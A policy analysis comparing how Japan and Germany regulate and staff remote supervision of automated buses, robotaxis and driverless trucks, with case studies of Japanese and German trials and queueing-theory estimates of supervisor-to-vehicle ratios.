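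Gifu has run an automated bus through its city centre since fiscal 2023. In January 2026 the city added a vehicle that can avoid obstacles and change lanes by itself. Gifu's newsletter *広報ぎふ* (2026) calls the vehicle Level 4-capable and invites residents to ride it without human intervention, but describes the service as a trial to prepare for full use.

Until 22 December 2026, a bus in Saga carries paying passengers on six round trips a day between the main station and a sports park. *全区間レベル4相当で初の有償運行！* (*Bus Magazine*, 2026) reports that the whole route runs at a level "equivalent to" Level 4. In Japanese trials, this wording usually means that the system does all the driving while a person remains legally responsible for taking over, so the trial does not need the new permit.

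A self-driving bus with two crew members on board crashed in the hot spring resort of Kinosaki on 9 November 2026, its first day of public service. The bus detected a large oncoming lorry, steered left to avoid it and scraped along a stone wall. The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day* reports that none of the six passengers was injured. The city of Toyooka, which includes Kinosaki, halted the service. More than three weeks later, it was still unclear when the bus would return, according to Ziegler's *Japanischer Thermalbadort muss nach Unfall Testbetrieb mit selbstfahrendem Bus auf unbestimmte Zeit* (2026).

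The Eiheiji cart failed to detect an obstacle, whereas the Kinosaki bus detected the lorry but made a poor manoeuvre to avoid it. A remote supervisor would have been of little use in either case, and in Kinosaki even two people on board did not prevent the collision. That one scrape is a reason to doubt that having someone on board makes an automated bus safe while the software is driving, though crew members can still help passengers and move the bus after a collision.

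The automated bus on the university loop in Tsukuba began "full operation" (*honkaku unkō*) on 2 October 2026. クラウド Watch's *「筑波大学循環」で自動運転バスの本格運行が10月2日スタート* (2026) names the five partners as the city, the University of Tsukuba, Kanto Railway, the telecoms company KDDI and its subsidiary KDDI Smart Mobility. "Full operation" means regular service at any level of automation, and the transport ministry used the same words for Eiheiji's Level 3 carts in 2021. The announcement is therefore not evidence that the Tsukuba bus has reached Level 4 or runs without a driver.

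### From 50 places to 10,000 vehicles

When the Eiheiji service halted in 2023, Japan was aiming for Level 4 vehicles in 50 places within three years, as Anis reported. The government's target is now 10,000 automated buses, taxis and long-distance lorries by fiscal 2030, according to 中部運輸局's *2027年度中の自動運転のレベル４の実現を目指して「７自治体」が取り組みます* (2026). That press release, from the transport ministry's bureau for central Japan, announces grants to seven local governments that hope to reach Level 4 during fiscal 2027.

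Japan is a long way from this target. The ministry official Takeshita writes in DIGITAL X's *自動運転×道路に関する国土交通省の取り組み【第2回】* (2026) that automated driving is already a service in some American and Chinese cities but has not become a business in Japan. Takeshita attributes this partly to strong public concern about safety.

The ministry published seven sets of measures in June 2026. One set includes choosing areas that will try to develop a sustainable business model, which Eiheiji had lacked, and studying how the Japan Transport Safety Board could investigate the causes of automated driving accidents. In Eiheiji, the institute that developed the driving system also explained why the system failed. An independent investigator could also ask about the monitoring room, for example what the supervisor saw and whether another arrangement would have prevented the accident.

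Another measure promotes what the ministry calls "Level 2++" cars, which use AI to drive themselves. The ministry wants public transport to use them early. They can make a driver's work easier, but each vehicle still needs a driver who is responsible for it.

The city of Fukui planned to run one 16-passenger bus around a 6.1-kilometre loop, five times a day, from 31 October to 27 November 2026. Its project outline, *ふくい自動運転導入プロジェクト* (2026), puts the year's budget at ¥82 million, or almost ¥590,000 for each of the 140 planned trips. The budget also covers surveys, technical checks and preparation for a permit, so it doesn't show what a regular service would cost. A city working towards Level 4 may spend this much public money before it can find out whether remote supervision reduces costs.

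### Driverless taxis planned for Tokyo

Taxis could expand Japanese driverless services fairly quickly. The American company Waymo plans to start in Tokyo in 2027 (Leggett, 2026, *Waymo to launch robotaxi service in Japan in 2027*). Its partners are the taxi app GO and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu, and they aim to have about 100 vehicles that year (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026, *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分*). They hope to be the first commercial Level 4 operation in Japan.

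Toyota also plans a driverless taxi service with Waymo in 2027, but by the end of October the companies had not decided where to launch it, according to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*. Uber is preparing a pilot in Tokyo and has signed an agreement with the taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu to support its operation, according to Mishra's *Uber, Hinomaru Kotsu partner on Tokyo robotaxi pilot* (2026).

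Driverless taxis with remote supervisors will need on-site responders who can reach any street in the service area. An established taxi company is a useful partner because it already has depots, mechanics and staff who know the city. Its former drivers could also become supervisors.

Supervising a fleet of 100 taxis would be much harder than supervising the carts at Eiheiji. The carts ran on a single car-free path, and staff always knew roughly where a cart would stop. A taxi could stop in front of a fire station or on a level crossing, and two could do so at once in different parts of the city.

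### One control centre for many operators

A supervisor in a town with only three carts has little to do between alarms. A centre that serves several towns could spread the cost of its staff and equipment over many more vehicles.

KDDI, one of the partners in Tsukuba, presented its idea for a "Mobility Control Center" in October 2026. The center would use AI to monitor self-driving vehicles and drones together, according to ケータイ Watch's *自動運転やドローンをAIで統合監視、KDDIが描く「モビリティコントロールセンター」【KDDI SUMMIT 2026】* (2026).

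Japanese law makes a shared centre possible because a permit holder may appoint a contractor's employees as supervisors. Some of the work would still grow with the number of customers. Every operator has to train its supervisors in its own operation plan and vehicles, so someone who covers five towns may need five courses. Each town also needs its own responders nearby.

AI could list the alarms on the screen with the most urgent first. It could not serve as the supervisor, because the rules on eyesight and hearing are plainly written for humans. If the software ranked an alarm too low and the supervisor reacted late, the bus operator would still be accountable to the commission for its contractor's mistake. Operators may therefore want a contract that specifies who pays for such mistakes.

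### Vehicles without a driver's seat

On 19 November 2026 the transport ministry published draft safety standards for vehicles that people cannot drive in the normal way. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the draft defines a new category of vehicle that has an automated driving system and cannot go faster than 6 km/h without it. The category has two classes, the first for vehicles that carry people and the second for those that do not.

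Vehicles in both classes may be built without a driver's seat. The ministry would therefore change rules written for vehicles with one, such as the requirement that a driver can see traffic behind the vehicle from that seat. Vehicles that carry nobody would be exempt from standards that protect occupants, including those for seats and seat belts.

The draft would bring the UN requirements of June 2026 for automated driving systems into Japanese law. Manufacturers seeking type approval would have to document how they manage safety during development and after the vehicles enter service. The public can comment until 19 December. Most of the rules are due to take effect on 27 December, but some of the rules on driving systems are due to take effect on 30 January 2027.

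The operator of such a vehicle will still need a permit from the public safety commission, and the supervisor's legal duties stay the same, but the speed limit could make the job harder in practice. When an ordinary automated bus breaks down, a colleague with the right licence can get in and drive it away. A vehicle in the new category would move only at walking pace. It could clear a junction, since 50 metres take half a minute, but driving it to a depot three kilometres away would take half an hour and hold up traffic. The operator will more often need a tow truck, and its plan for the commission will have to explain where the truck comes from.

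The new vehicles also prevent operators from introducing an automated bus in the usual way, with a safety driver who can take over at normal speed. A crew member could still press a stop button and look after passengers, but the operator would have to gain experience with a different vehicle first or rely on the driving system and remote supervisor from the first day on the road.

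## Germany, 2022 to 2026: approvals, trials and the few driverless operations

Germany has almost no experience with technical supervisors in regular service. In April 2026 the KBA told the Bundestag's research service that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit, the first approval required for regular service. By then, the cart service in Eiheiji, Japan, had carried passengers for almost three years with no staff on board and had since closed. German operators have run many tests, but nearly all with a safety driver.

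### Regular service and testing permits

A manufacturer that wants to put a Level 4 vehicle into regular service can apply for the German operating permit or for EU approval. Since 2022, EU rules have allowed the KBA to approve Level 4 vehicles in small series of up to 1,500 a year, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. These approvals are valid throughout the EU and cover vehicles that serve a defined area, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves in a suitable car park. The European Commission defended the limit in 2022 by pointing out that companies had tested only a few prototypes worldwide and that the industry expected low numbers for two or three years.

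Tests need a different permit, under section 1i of the Road Traffic Act. German state authorities used to approve tests. Since the 2022 ordinance, the KBA has issued the permits and the vehicle's keeper applies for them, according to the KBA's *Testing approval*.

Somebody on site must be able to override a test vehicle, which is awkward for vehicles without a driver's seat. Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes this problem for the U-Shift, a modular vehicle whose drive unit has no place for a driver. The proposed solution was to add a driver's place for the tests.

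Tests with a safety driver also provide little evidence about remote supervision, because watching the road all day is different from reacting in a control room to the first alarm in three hours.

According to *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*, the KBA publishes a regularly updated list of the testing permits it has issued. The number of permits is a poor measure of experience because their scope varies widely. One covers a single truck on 400 metres of road. Early permits were for particular routes or cities. In March 2025 the supplier ZF received a nationwide permit for buses, excluding motorways and roads with speed limits above 100 km/h. The Chinese company Momenta may now test its robotaxis on urban roads anywhere in Germany.

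### A car park at Stuttgart airport

In November 2022 the KBA approved a driverless system for commercial use for the first time. It allowed Bosch and Mercedes-Benz to operate a parking system in one car park at Stuttgart airport. The driver gets out near the entrance and starts the system with a phone app, and the empty car drives to a free space. Bosch's sensors in the building monitor the route and guide the car.

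The KBA's April 2026 answer implies that either this approval was not a Level 4 operating permit or no car still holds such a permit.

The car park is weak evidence about supervision on a road. The cars move slowly and there is little other traffic. A car that stops has no passengers to reassure, and staff can walk to it in a few minutes. The car park lacks most of what makes a technical supervisor's job difficult, such as deciding whether a car may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry.

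### Four hundred metres in Edermünde

In September 2026 a truck with no cab, steering wheel or pedals began supplying a Lidl supermarket in Edermünde, near Kassel in Hesse. Einride, the Swedish company that makes the truck, said it ran daily with no driver or safety operator on board, under the first KBA permit of its kind.

The permit for Einride and Lidl's driverless truck is for testing. The KBA issued it on 14 August 2026, and it expires on 28 February 2027, according to *Fahrerloser Lkw* (Jendrischik, 2026). It requires a car with a driver to follow the truck, a condition that Einride and Lidl left out of their announcement. The truck may go no faster than 25 km/h. It drives at night, according to *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw* (Kellerhoff, 2026).

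During the first phase, a "local operator" from the escort car loads and unloads the truck. A technical supervisor monitors it remotely and can switch off the driving function. Einride does not disclose how many people staff this post, so outsiders cannot calculate a supervision ratio. But with one person in the car and another at the remote site, each trip requires at least two people, compared with one for an ordinary truck.

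Presumably someone in the escort car is the on-site technical supervisor that the Act requires for tests, or the KBA granted an exemption. The remote supervisor resembles the one the law requires for regular service, except that a colleague a few metres behind the truck can deal with most problems in person.

The supervisor also has very little driving to supervise. The truck covers the 400 metres between the warehouse and the shop up to three times a day, taking about a minute each way at top speed. Three return trips every night for the four-month project would total about 12 hours of driving, so even a perfect record would prove little about the supervisor or the truck.

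The KBA's caution shows that a cab-less vehicle still has a long way to go. Jendrischik argues that the project is valuable for the permit rather than the transport, because Einride has shown that such a truck can get through the approval procedure. This seems right, as long as "approval" means permission for a tightly controlled test.

According to Herger (2026), in *Lorenz Begins Operating Einride's Autonomous Trucks*, four Einride trucks move up to 1,200 pallets a day between a factory of the snack maker Lorenz and its central warehouse. At that rate, they could carry as much in three days as Lidl expects its truck to carry in four months (a little over 3,000 pallets). Lorenz says this is not a pilot project. However, Herger describes the trucks as part of the plant's operations and mentions no KBA permit. If they stay on private ground closed to the public, the road traffic rules on technical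 supervisors do not apply, and Lorenz can arrange supervision largely as it likes.

### Shuttles with a driver and a control room

Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia is testing the ID. Buzz AD, a self-driving electric minibus, in Hamburg as part of a public transport project called Alike. Jendrischik lists it among the German trials of vehicles with a driver's seat, where a safety driver has almost always been at the wheel.

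According to the Bundestag's research service, Volkswagen planned to start robotaxi services for business customers in Germany in 2026 with the ID. Buzz AD, and Mercedes-Benz planned the same with its S-Class. But in late November, Kellerhoff's *9 Jahre Testmodus* (2026) still described Germany's remaining bus and shuttle projects as in testing or moving on to new research.

The Kira trial in Darmstadt and the district of Offenbach came closer to the technical supervisor's job. The project planned for six on-demand shuttles. ITS International's *Live traffic testing for Germany's Level 4 autonomous shuttles* reports that the vehicle made all the driving decisions and that technical supervisory staff monitored its manoeuvres. A driver was always on board.

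Rehearsing with a driver on board is sensible because control-room staff can learn to read the vehicle's messages and practise talking to passengers while the driver handles anything dangerous. But the driver also hides the supervisor's mistakes. If the control room takes two minutes to answer a shuttle that is blocking a junction, the driver will probably have moved it by then. A trial that shows the equipment works therefore can't easily show whether one person in the control room would be enough.

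Berlin's transport company BVG is running the project NoWeL4 from April 2023 to June 2027, according to *Autonome Shuttle-Bus-Projekte in Deutschland*, a list by VDV, the association of German transport companies. The project aims to get a driverless fleet approved and into service. Test passengers in the north-west of the city book by app and board at virtual stops, which are marked on a map but have no sign or shelter.

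Germany has also tested trucks on faster roads. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Goal achieved* calls the ATLAS-L4 project the first use of the German act for truck traffic between logistics hubs. About 150 engineers worked on it for three years. The MAN truck had a driver's seat and the project was still research when it ended in May 2025, although its press release announced that the driverless truck on the road had become reality.

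### What the operators did in Bad Birnbach and Monheim

Two small towns ran automated buses for much longer than any of these projects. Bad Birnbach, a Bavarian spa town, started Germany's first automated bus line on public roads in October 2017 and closed it at the end of 2024. Monheim am Rhein, between Düsseldorf and Cologne, opened its line a little over two years after Bad Birnbach. Five minibuses from the French manufacturer EasyMile ran between the old town and the main bus station as part of the regular public transport network. The service's last day was 28 September 2025.

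The buses carried more than 110,000 passengers in Bad Birnbach and around 120,000 in Monheim. Yet Kellerhoff reports that every bus in Monheim had an operator on board until the last day of service. The manufacturer had designed the buses for up to 45 km/h, but their approval allowed only 16 km/h.

The operator was also needed in practice, because shuttles of this generation typically followed a programmed line and stopped when something stood in the way. If a van was parked on the line, the operator had to steer around it by hand.

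A technical supervisor in a control room could not simply have taken over from Monheim's operators, who were doing what the driving system could not. A supervisor can release a manoeuvre, but the bus has to carry it out, and a bus that cannot plan a path around a van cannot do that.

Remote driving might have helped, since a remote driver could have steered around the van. In July 2025, two months before the Monheim service ended, the federal government issued an ordinance that allows remote driving. The towns would still have needed suitable vehicles and a reliable video link.

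The operators were also expensive. Monheim's buses covered more than 300,000 kilometres, or about 2.5 kilometres per passenger. At 16 km/h, the town paid for more than nine minutes of an operator's time per passenger, not counting stops and breaks. A full-size bus with an ordinary driver could have carried the same people for less. This is a strong argument for taking the operator off the bus, but neither town reached that stage in those years.

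The manufacturer, EasyMile, withdrew from passenger transport, which according to Kellerhoff played a decisive part in the closure of both services. Unlike an old diesel bus, which any competent mechanic can keep running, these vehicles depend on their manufacturer for updates to the driving software.

### Waymo's plan for Munich

In mid-September 2026 the American robotaxi company Waymo announced that it would begin test drives in Munich. It wants to offer rides to the public there in late 2027, the same year it plans to start in Tokyo.

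*Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) points out that Waymo would need the three approvals for the vehicle, the area and registration, and a fourth under passenger transport law. Anyone who carries passengers for money needs this fourth permit and a place of business in Germany. It may be the easiest of the four to get. A study cited by the Bundestag's research service predicts that the ordinance's rules for keepers and technical supervisors will cover most of what this permit requires. German law has also had categories for on-demand services since 2021, and the authorities can make exceptions for trials of limited length.

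If Waymo sought approval under the EU's rules, the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year would not be a serious problem for a service in a single city. Kizilirmak counts more than 8,000 commercial robotaxis in over 20 American and Chinese cities, an average of fewer than 400 per city.

Finding supervisors may take more effort. Waymo would need enough qualified engineers or technicians, and their assistants, to cover a service that presumably runs day and night. It would also need crews in Munich who can reach a broken-down car. Momenta and Uber plan to test in the same city, so they may look for the same people.

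The Munich service is still only a plan, and its first stage could run with a testing permit and a safety driver, as in Hamburg. If it opens on time without a safety driver, its supervisors will probably deal with more blocked lanes and confused passengers in a month than the Lidl truck's supervisor will during the whole test.

### Why so few vehicles have got beyond testing

The limits of the technology explain well why Germany had so few driverless operations in the early years. The buses that Bad Birnbach and Monheim could buy were slow and needed an operator, and in 2026 the KBA still wants a car to follow a truck that travels at 25 km/h. Thousands of robotaxis now work without a driver in the United States and China, but those systems may need a lot of further work to meet German requirements on German streets. Waymo's tests should help to show whether they do.

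The approval process has slowed deployment, partly by design. Kizilirmak considers the long testing phase an understandable result of a system that puts proof of safety before rapid growth. The industry association Bitkom complains that states and municipalities apply the rules differently. In 2024, the transport ministry published a guide to make decisions on operating areas more uniform, but it is only a recommendation.

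Differences between the states cannot explain much of the delay so far, because in April 2026 no vehicle had the permit it needs before a state authority decides on its operating area. Bitkom's complaint may well become important once several vehicles reach that stage. The KBA's figure of zero does not show whether manufacturers applied and failed or never applied.

The Bundestag's research service reviewed studies and industry statements and concluded that the main obstacle was instead the lack of international rules and technical standards. Without them, a manufacturer that develops a vehicle for German requirements cannot sell enough of them abroad to pay for the work.

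The best explanation for the two closures is that manufacturers left the market. EasyMile's exit left two towns with buses they could not keep running. It doesn't explain why no other company had an approved vehicle ready to replace them, though the market may have been too small to be worthwhile.

*Around 15 pilot projects for autonomous driving in Germany* reports that experts have long criticised the country's patchwork of federally funded pilot projects, most of which were not designed to last. The VDV argues that manufacturers need large orders before they can plan their factories. But transport companies can hardly place large orders for vehicles that lack approval. Ingo Wortmann, the VDV's president, wants to end this deadlock and says "We don't need more test runs or laboratories".

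Level 3 cars need neither a technical supervisor nor an approved operating area, but they still did not sell well enough for Mercedes-Benz and BMW to keep offering them. Both companies obtained KBA approval for Level 3 systems and sold them as an option for about €6,000. Early in 2026, both announced that they would drop the systems. BMW blamed a mismatch between the cost and what customers wanted, and press reports gave much the same reason for Mercedes-Benz.

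Of the possible explanations for Germany's few driverless operations, the supervision requirements have the least evidence. Requiring an engineer or technician could make a large service expensive, and that prospect may already discourage some operators. But the rules for regular service have not yet applied to any vehicle with a Level 4 operating permit, so no operator has had to give up because of them.

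The testing rules are a more plausible obstacle. A company that wants to prove its vehicle needs nobody on board or nearby must first test it with someone there, and pay that person for every kilometre. Testing is hardest for makers of vehicles without a driver's seat, who must add one, as at DLR, or have a car follow the vehicle. These costs are probably small for a large manufacturer compared with developing the driving system, but for a town with five minibuses they can be most of the service's running costs.

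## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Neither Germany nor Japan has set a legal limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, so Eiheiji's ratio of one person to three carts was not a legal maximum. The practical number depends mostly on how often the vehicles need help and whether they need it at the same time.

### Who decides when the law has no number

The German federal government addressed the question in one sentence of the reasoning for its 2021 bill, writing that one supervisor may be responsible for several vehicles "so long as performance of the relevant duties is ensured in each case". Under this test, one person on duty might be enough for 50 shuttles that hardly ever need help, but not for five unreliable ones.

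In practice, the authority that approves the operating area decides how many vehicles one person can supervise, since the keeper has to show it that deactivation and release are possible at all times (*zu jeder Zeit*). Under the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the authority can add conditions to the approval, even after the service has started, if they are necessary to secure suitable staff and equipment. This power seems to allow a condition such as "no more than eight vehicles per supervisor on duty".

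An authority that doesn't limit how many vehicles one person can supervise may take a long time to notice that a supervisor has too many. State authorities expected to re-examine about one operating area in ten each year, according to the cost estimate in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's draft ordinance, *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022).

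The meaning of "at all times" is also unclear. Bitkom complains that the ordinance doesn't define the phrase, and fears that authorities could suspend or revoke an approval because of a brief loss of the mobile network. Bitkom wants the requirement to count as met if the system works continuously and has suitable backups.

Bitkom is concerned with radio links, but a busy supervisor raises the same problem. While the supervisor is talking to passengers in one shuttle, nobody may be free to release a manoeuvre for another. On the strictest reading, each vehicle would need its own supervisor, which the government clearly did not intend. Some waiting must therefore be acceptable, but no official text specifies how much. Deactivation is less of a problem because a supervisor can interrupt a conversation to press a button, whereas judging whether a shuttle can safely pass a lorry takes longer.

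In Japan, the public safety commission judges staffing when it reviews the operation plan, so an operator has to justify its staffing for a specific fleet before the service starts. The police guidance gives no ratio of vehicles to supervisors and no formula for calculating one. Adding a vehicle needs permission, so the commission can reconsider the staffing each time the fleet grows. In Germany, by contrast, an approval may contain no staffing figure.

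### What German operators expected in 2022

To estimate costs, the German ministry assumed that a keeper would run four vehicles in one operating area and train ten employees for the supervisor's work. The estimate drew on interviews with potential keepers, so these figures give some idea of what transport companies had in mind, but they are not limits.

A staff of ten for four vehicles would put only two people on duty at a time, because staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. The companies also planned to place the job in their existing control rooms, where the staff presumably have other work.

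The companies expected to write at least 25 reports a week on the four vehicles, more than for ordinary buses, because the technology was new. The ministry estimated that writing these reports would cost all keepers together €1.8 million a year. Its training figures imply about 80 operating areas, so each report would cost roughly €17, or a little over half an hour of work at the mid-level wage of €32.20 an hour. At that rate, which is approximate because the totals are rounded, the reports on 12 vehicles would fill one person's 40-hour week.

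Paperwork limits the number of vehicles one person can supervise less directly than live requests do, because supervisors can write reports in a quiet hour or pass some of the work to colleagues. The exception is the inquiry normally required before a stopped shuttle may continue, which may keep other vehicles waiting.

### A queue for one supervisor

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how quickly the waits grow. Suppose that each vehicle requests help once every two hours on average, and that the requests arrive independently and the supervisor handles them in order. Each request takes three minutes on average, and the handling times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are much longer than the average.

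Mathematicians call this an M/M/1 queue. The two Ms stand for random arrivals and random handling times without memory, and the 1 for a single server, here the supervisor. With *n* vehicles, the formulas are:

- Requests per minute: λ = n / 120
- Share of time the supervisor is busy: ρ = 3λ = n / 40
- Mean wait before the supervisor turns to a request, in minutes: W = 3ρ / (1 − ρ)

With 10 vehicles, the supervisor is busy 25% of the time, and a vehicle waits 3 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 1 minute on average. With 30 vehicles, the supervisor is busy 75% of the time, and the average wait rises to 3 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 9 minutes. At 40 vehicles, the supervisor would have no spare time, and the queue would keep growing.

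A supervisor can be idle for part of a shift and still have no room for more vehicles, because requests arrive at irregular intervals and several may come within a few minutes. The supervisor of 30 vehicles is idle for a quarter of the shift, but about one request in three has to wait for more than ten minutes. With 10 vehicles, only about one in 50 does.

The simple model overestimates waiting times when one person supervises many vehicles. It assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many vehicles are already waiting, but a shuttle stopped behind a lorry doesn't usually send a second request. Correcting for this reduces the mean wait with 30 vehicles from nine minutes to about five and a half, which is still a long time to block a lane.

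On the other hand, the model may underestimate waits when some cases are long. Suppose 19 out of 20 requests take a minute and a half and the twentieth, an accident, takes about half an hour. The average is still three minutes, and the supervisor of 10 vehicles is still busy only 25% of the time. But the mean wait rises from one minute to almost three, because two or three other vehicles are likely to request help while the supervisor handles the accident.

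This matters particularly in Japan, where the supervisor has fewer brief decisions to make. Duties such as getting a bus off a level crossing are probably rarer but take much longer. A Japanese supervisor could have little to do for most of the week and still be busy with one bus when a second has an accident.

In Germany, the manufacturer's software largely determines how often and how early a vehicle alerts the control room, while the keeper decides how many people are on duty to respond. A warning that is early enough when the control room has 5 vehicles may be too late when it has 30.

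### Three people sharing thirty vehicles

An operator with 30 vehicles and three supervisors could assign 10 vehicles to each supervisor, or have all three share the whole fleet, with whoever is free taking the next request. Sharing works much better because a vehicle waits only when all three supervisors are busy.

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the mathematics for telephone exchanges in the early 20th century. His formula, now called Erlang C, gives the probability that a request has to wait. Let *a* be the average number of people needed at any moment, which is again n / 40, and let *c* be the number on duty:

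- X = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)
- Probability of waiting = X / (S + X), where S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for k from 0 to c − 1
- Mean wait in minutes = 3 × probability of waiting / (c − a)

For 30 vehicles and three people, a = 0.75. Then X = (0.75³ / 6) × 3 / 2.25 = 0.094 and S = 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² / 2 = 2.031. The probability of waiting is 0.094 / 2.125, or about 4%, and the mean wait is under four seconds.

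| Arrangement | Share of time each person is busy | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 10 vehicles | 25% | 25% | 1 minute |
| One person, 20 vehicles | 50% | 50% | 3 minutes |
| One person, 30 vehicles | 75% | 75% | 9 minutes |
| Three people sharing 30 vehicles | 25% | 4% | 4 seconds |
| Three people sharing 74 vehicles | 62% | 38% | 1 minute |

If the operator accepts a mean wait of one minute, three people can share 74 vehicles, or almost 25 each. Working separately, they could manage only 10 each. Larger teams benefit more from sharing. Seventy people could share 2,240 such vehicles, or 32 each. Each person would be busy 80% of the time, but fewer than 5% of requests would have to wait.

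It would therefore be hard to set a sensible legal maximum for the number of vehicles per supervisor. A limit of 10 would needlessly restrict a large control centre, while a limit of 30 would allow a small town to leave its shuttles waiting for minutes. A rule on response times would be fairer to both, but the regulator would have to measure those times.

Sharing vehicles among supervisors makes it less clear who was legally responsible for which one. In a shared control room, three people may all be able to deactivate the same shuttle and release its manoeuvres. The software can record who accepts a request, but nobody is assigned to a request that is still in the queue. If the waiting shuttle is then involved in an accident, each of the three can say that they were busy with another vehicle, and the dispute becomes about whether the operator had enough staff.

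Supervisors who share vehicles can also miss information. If a shuttle reports a weak brake to one supervisor and ten minutes later requests permission from another to pass a lorry, the second supervisor needs to see the earlier report. Some operators might prefer a mixed system, in which each vehicle has a main supervisor and colleagues help only when that person is busy. A German pool that covers several types of vehicle also needs supervisors with the training and licence for each type.

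### Too much work and too little

In the queue model, a supervisor works equally well at any load. Experiments on people who supervise several uncrewed vehicles suggest that they perform worse when the load is very low or very high. The two most relevant experiments come from military research or simulated uncrewed vehicles rather than road traffic.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 members of the US Navy in a simulator. Each person monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. Participants with 16 missiles performed significantly worse on three measures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance begins to suffer seriously when people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

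In the queue example, one supervisor with 28 vehicles is busy 70% of the time. The mean wait is then seven minutes, so most operators would have to hire a second person to keep traffic moving before the first was overworked. In a large team, 70 people sharing 2,240 vehicles have almost no queue, but they are busy 80% of the time, which is above the proposed threshold. A control centre that looks only at its response times could therefore overload its staff without noticing.

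Too little work causes other problems. For *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had people supervise a group of simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average they were distracted for almost half of the time.

A supervisor in a small service is in a similar situation. In the queue example, 10 vehicles produce a request every 12 minutes and 4 vehicles produce one every 30 minutes. Supervising fewer vehicles therefore shortens the queue but doesn't necessarily make the supervisor more attentive.

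Distraction did not always lead to poor results. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% below the best, apparently because they checked the system at regular intervals. This gives some support to the German and Japanese decision not to require constant watching. An alarm that a distracted supervisor cannot miss is probably more useful than telling supervisors to concentrate for eight hours.

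Neither experiment is a good basis for a specific ratio on the road, because the participants did not have to reassure passengers or judge from camera images whether a cyclist might come around a lorry. The time such tasks take greatly affects how long vehicles wait. If a request takes six minutes rather than three, the mean wait with 10 vehicles rises from one minute to six.

### What robotaxi companies report

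Large robotaxi operators have much higher ratios than Eiheiji had. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary whose robotaxi business has since closed, said in November 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The vehicles in the queue example need help for 3 minutes in every 120, or 2.5% of the time, so the example is realistic for a robotaxi of that period. Cruise's figures imply that its assistants were busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

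Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If all the cars were on the road and needed help 2.5% of the time, they would keep 75 agents constantly busy. So the cars must need help less often than that, or much of the fleet must be parked at any given time.

These figures don't show that one German technical supervisor could look after 43 shuttles, because other Waymo staff do much of what German law assigns to the supervisor. Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer questions sent by the driving software in particular situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) mentions a separate rider support team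 that contacts passengers when a trip is interrupted. It also has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. A fair comparison would count at least some of these people, as well as the crews who collect stranded cars.

The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on the size of the team. When one Waymo agent is busy, another can respond, but a town with one supervisor has no such backup. If a small German or Japanese operator copied Waymo's ratio, its vehicles would wait far longer for help than Waymo's, even if they were equally good.

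### When every vehicle asks at once

All of these calculations assume that vehicles request help independently, as when one shuttle meets a parked lorry and another has a dirty sensor an hour later. But some events affect the whole fleet at once, and then the advantage of sharing supervisors almost disappears.

Suppose all 30 vehicles request help in the same minute. If three supervisors share them, the average wait is about 12.5 minutes, and the last vehicle waits 27 minutes. If each supervisor is assigned 10 vehicles, the average wait is 13.5 minutes. Sharing normally works because a supervisor is free to help, so it makes little difference when all three are busy.

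On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut electricity to almost a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everybody has to stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog that delayed the answers.

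Some traffic lights were out from noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests to the remote staff rose well above their usual level, and the staff took longer to respond. Some cars waited at junctions for a response, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

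In its filing, Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car could not proceed without outside help, under the commission's definition. This figure overstates the problem with the traffic lights because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion and the behaviour of other drivers. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to collect the car in the remaining cases, fewer than 64, and Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved.

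Most of the cars were therefore able to drive but were stuck because they had sent a query that nobody had answered yet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo disagrees that the event calls for new rules, and told the commission that its cars had dealt successfully with the vast majority of dark traffic lights. But Missy Cummings, who carried out the two experiments with her colleagues, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

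Answering the requests one at a time may not have been enough in any case. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system presents each one as a separate case. For example, confirming that the third car in a line may go does not help while the first is still waiting. Supervisors need a map of the whole jam and someone to coordinate them.

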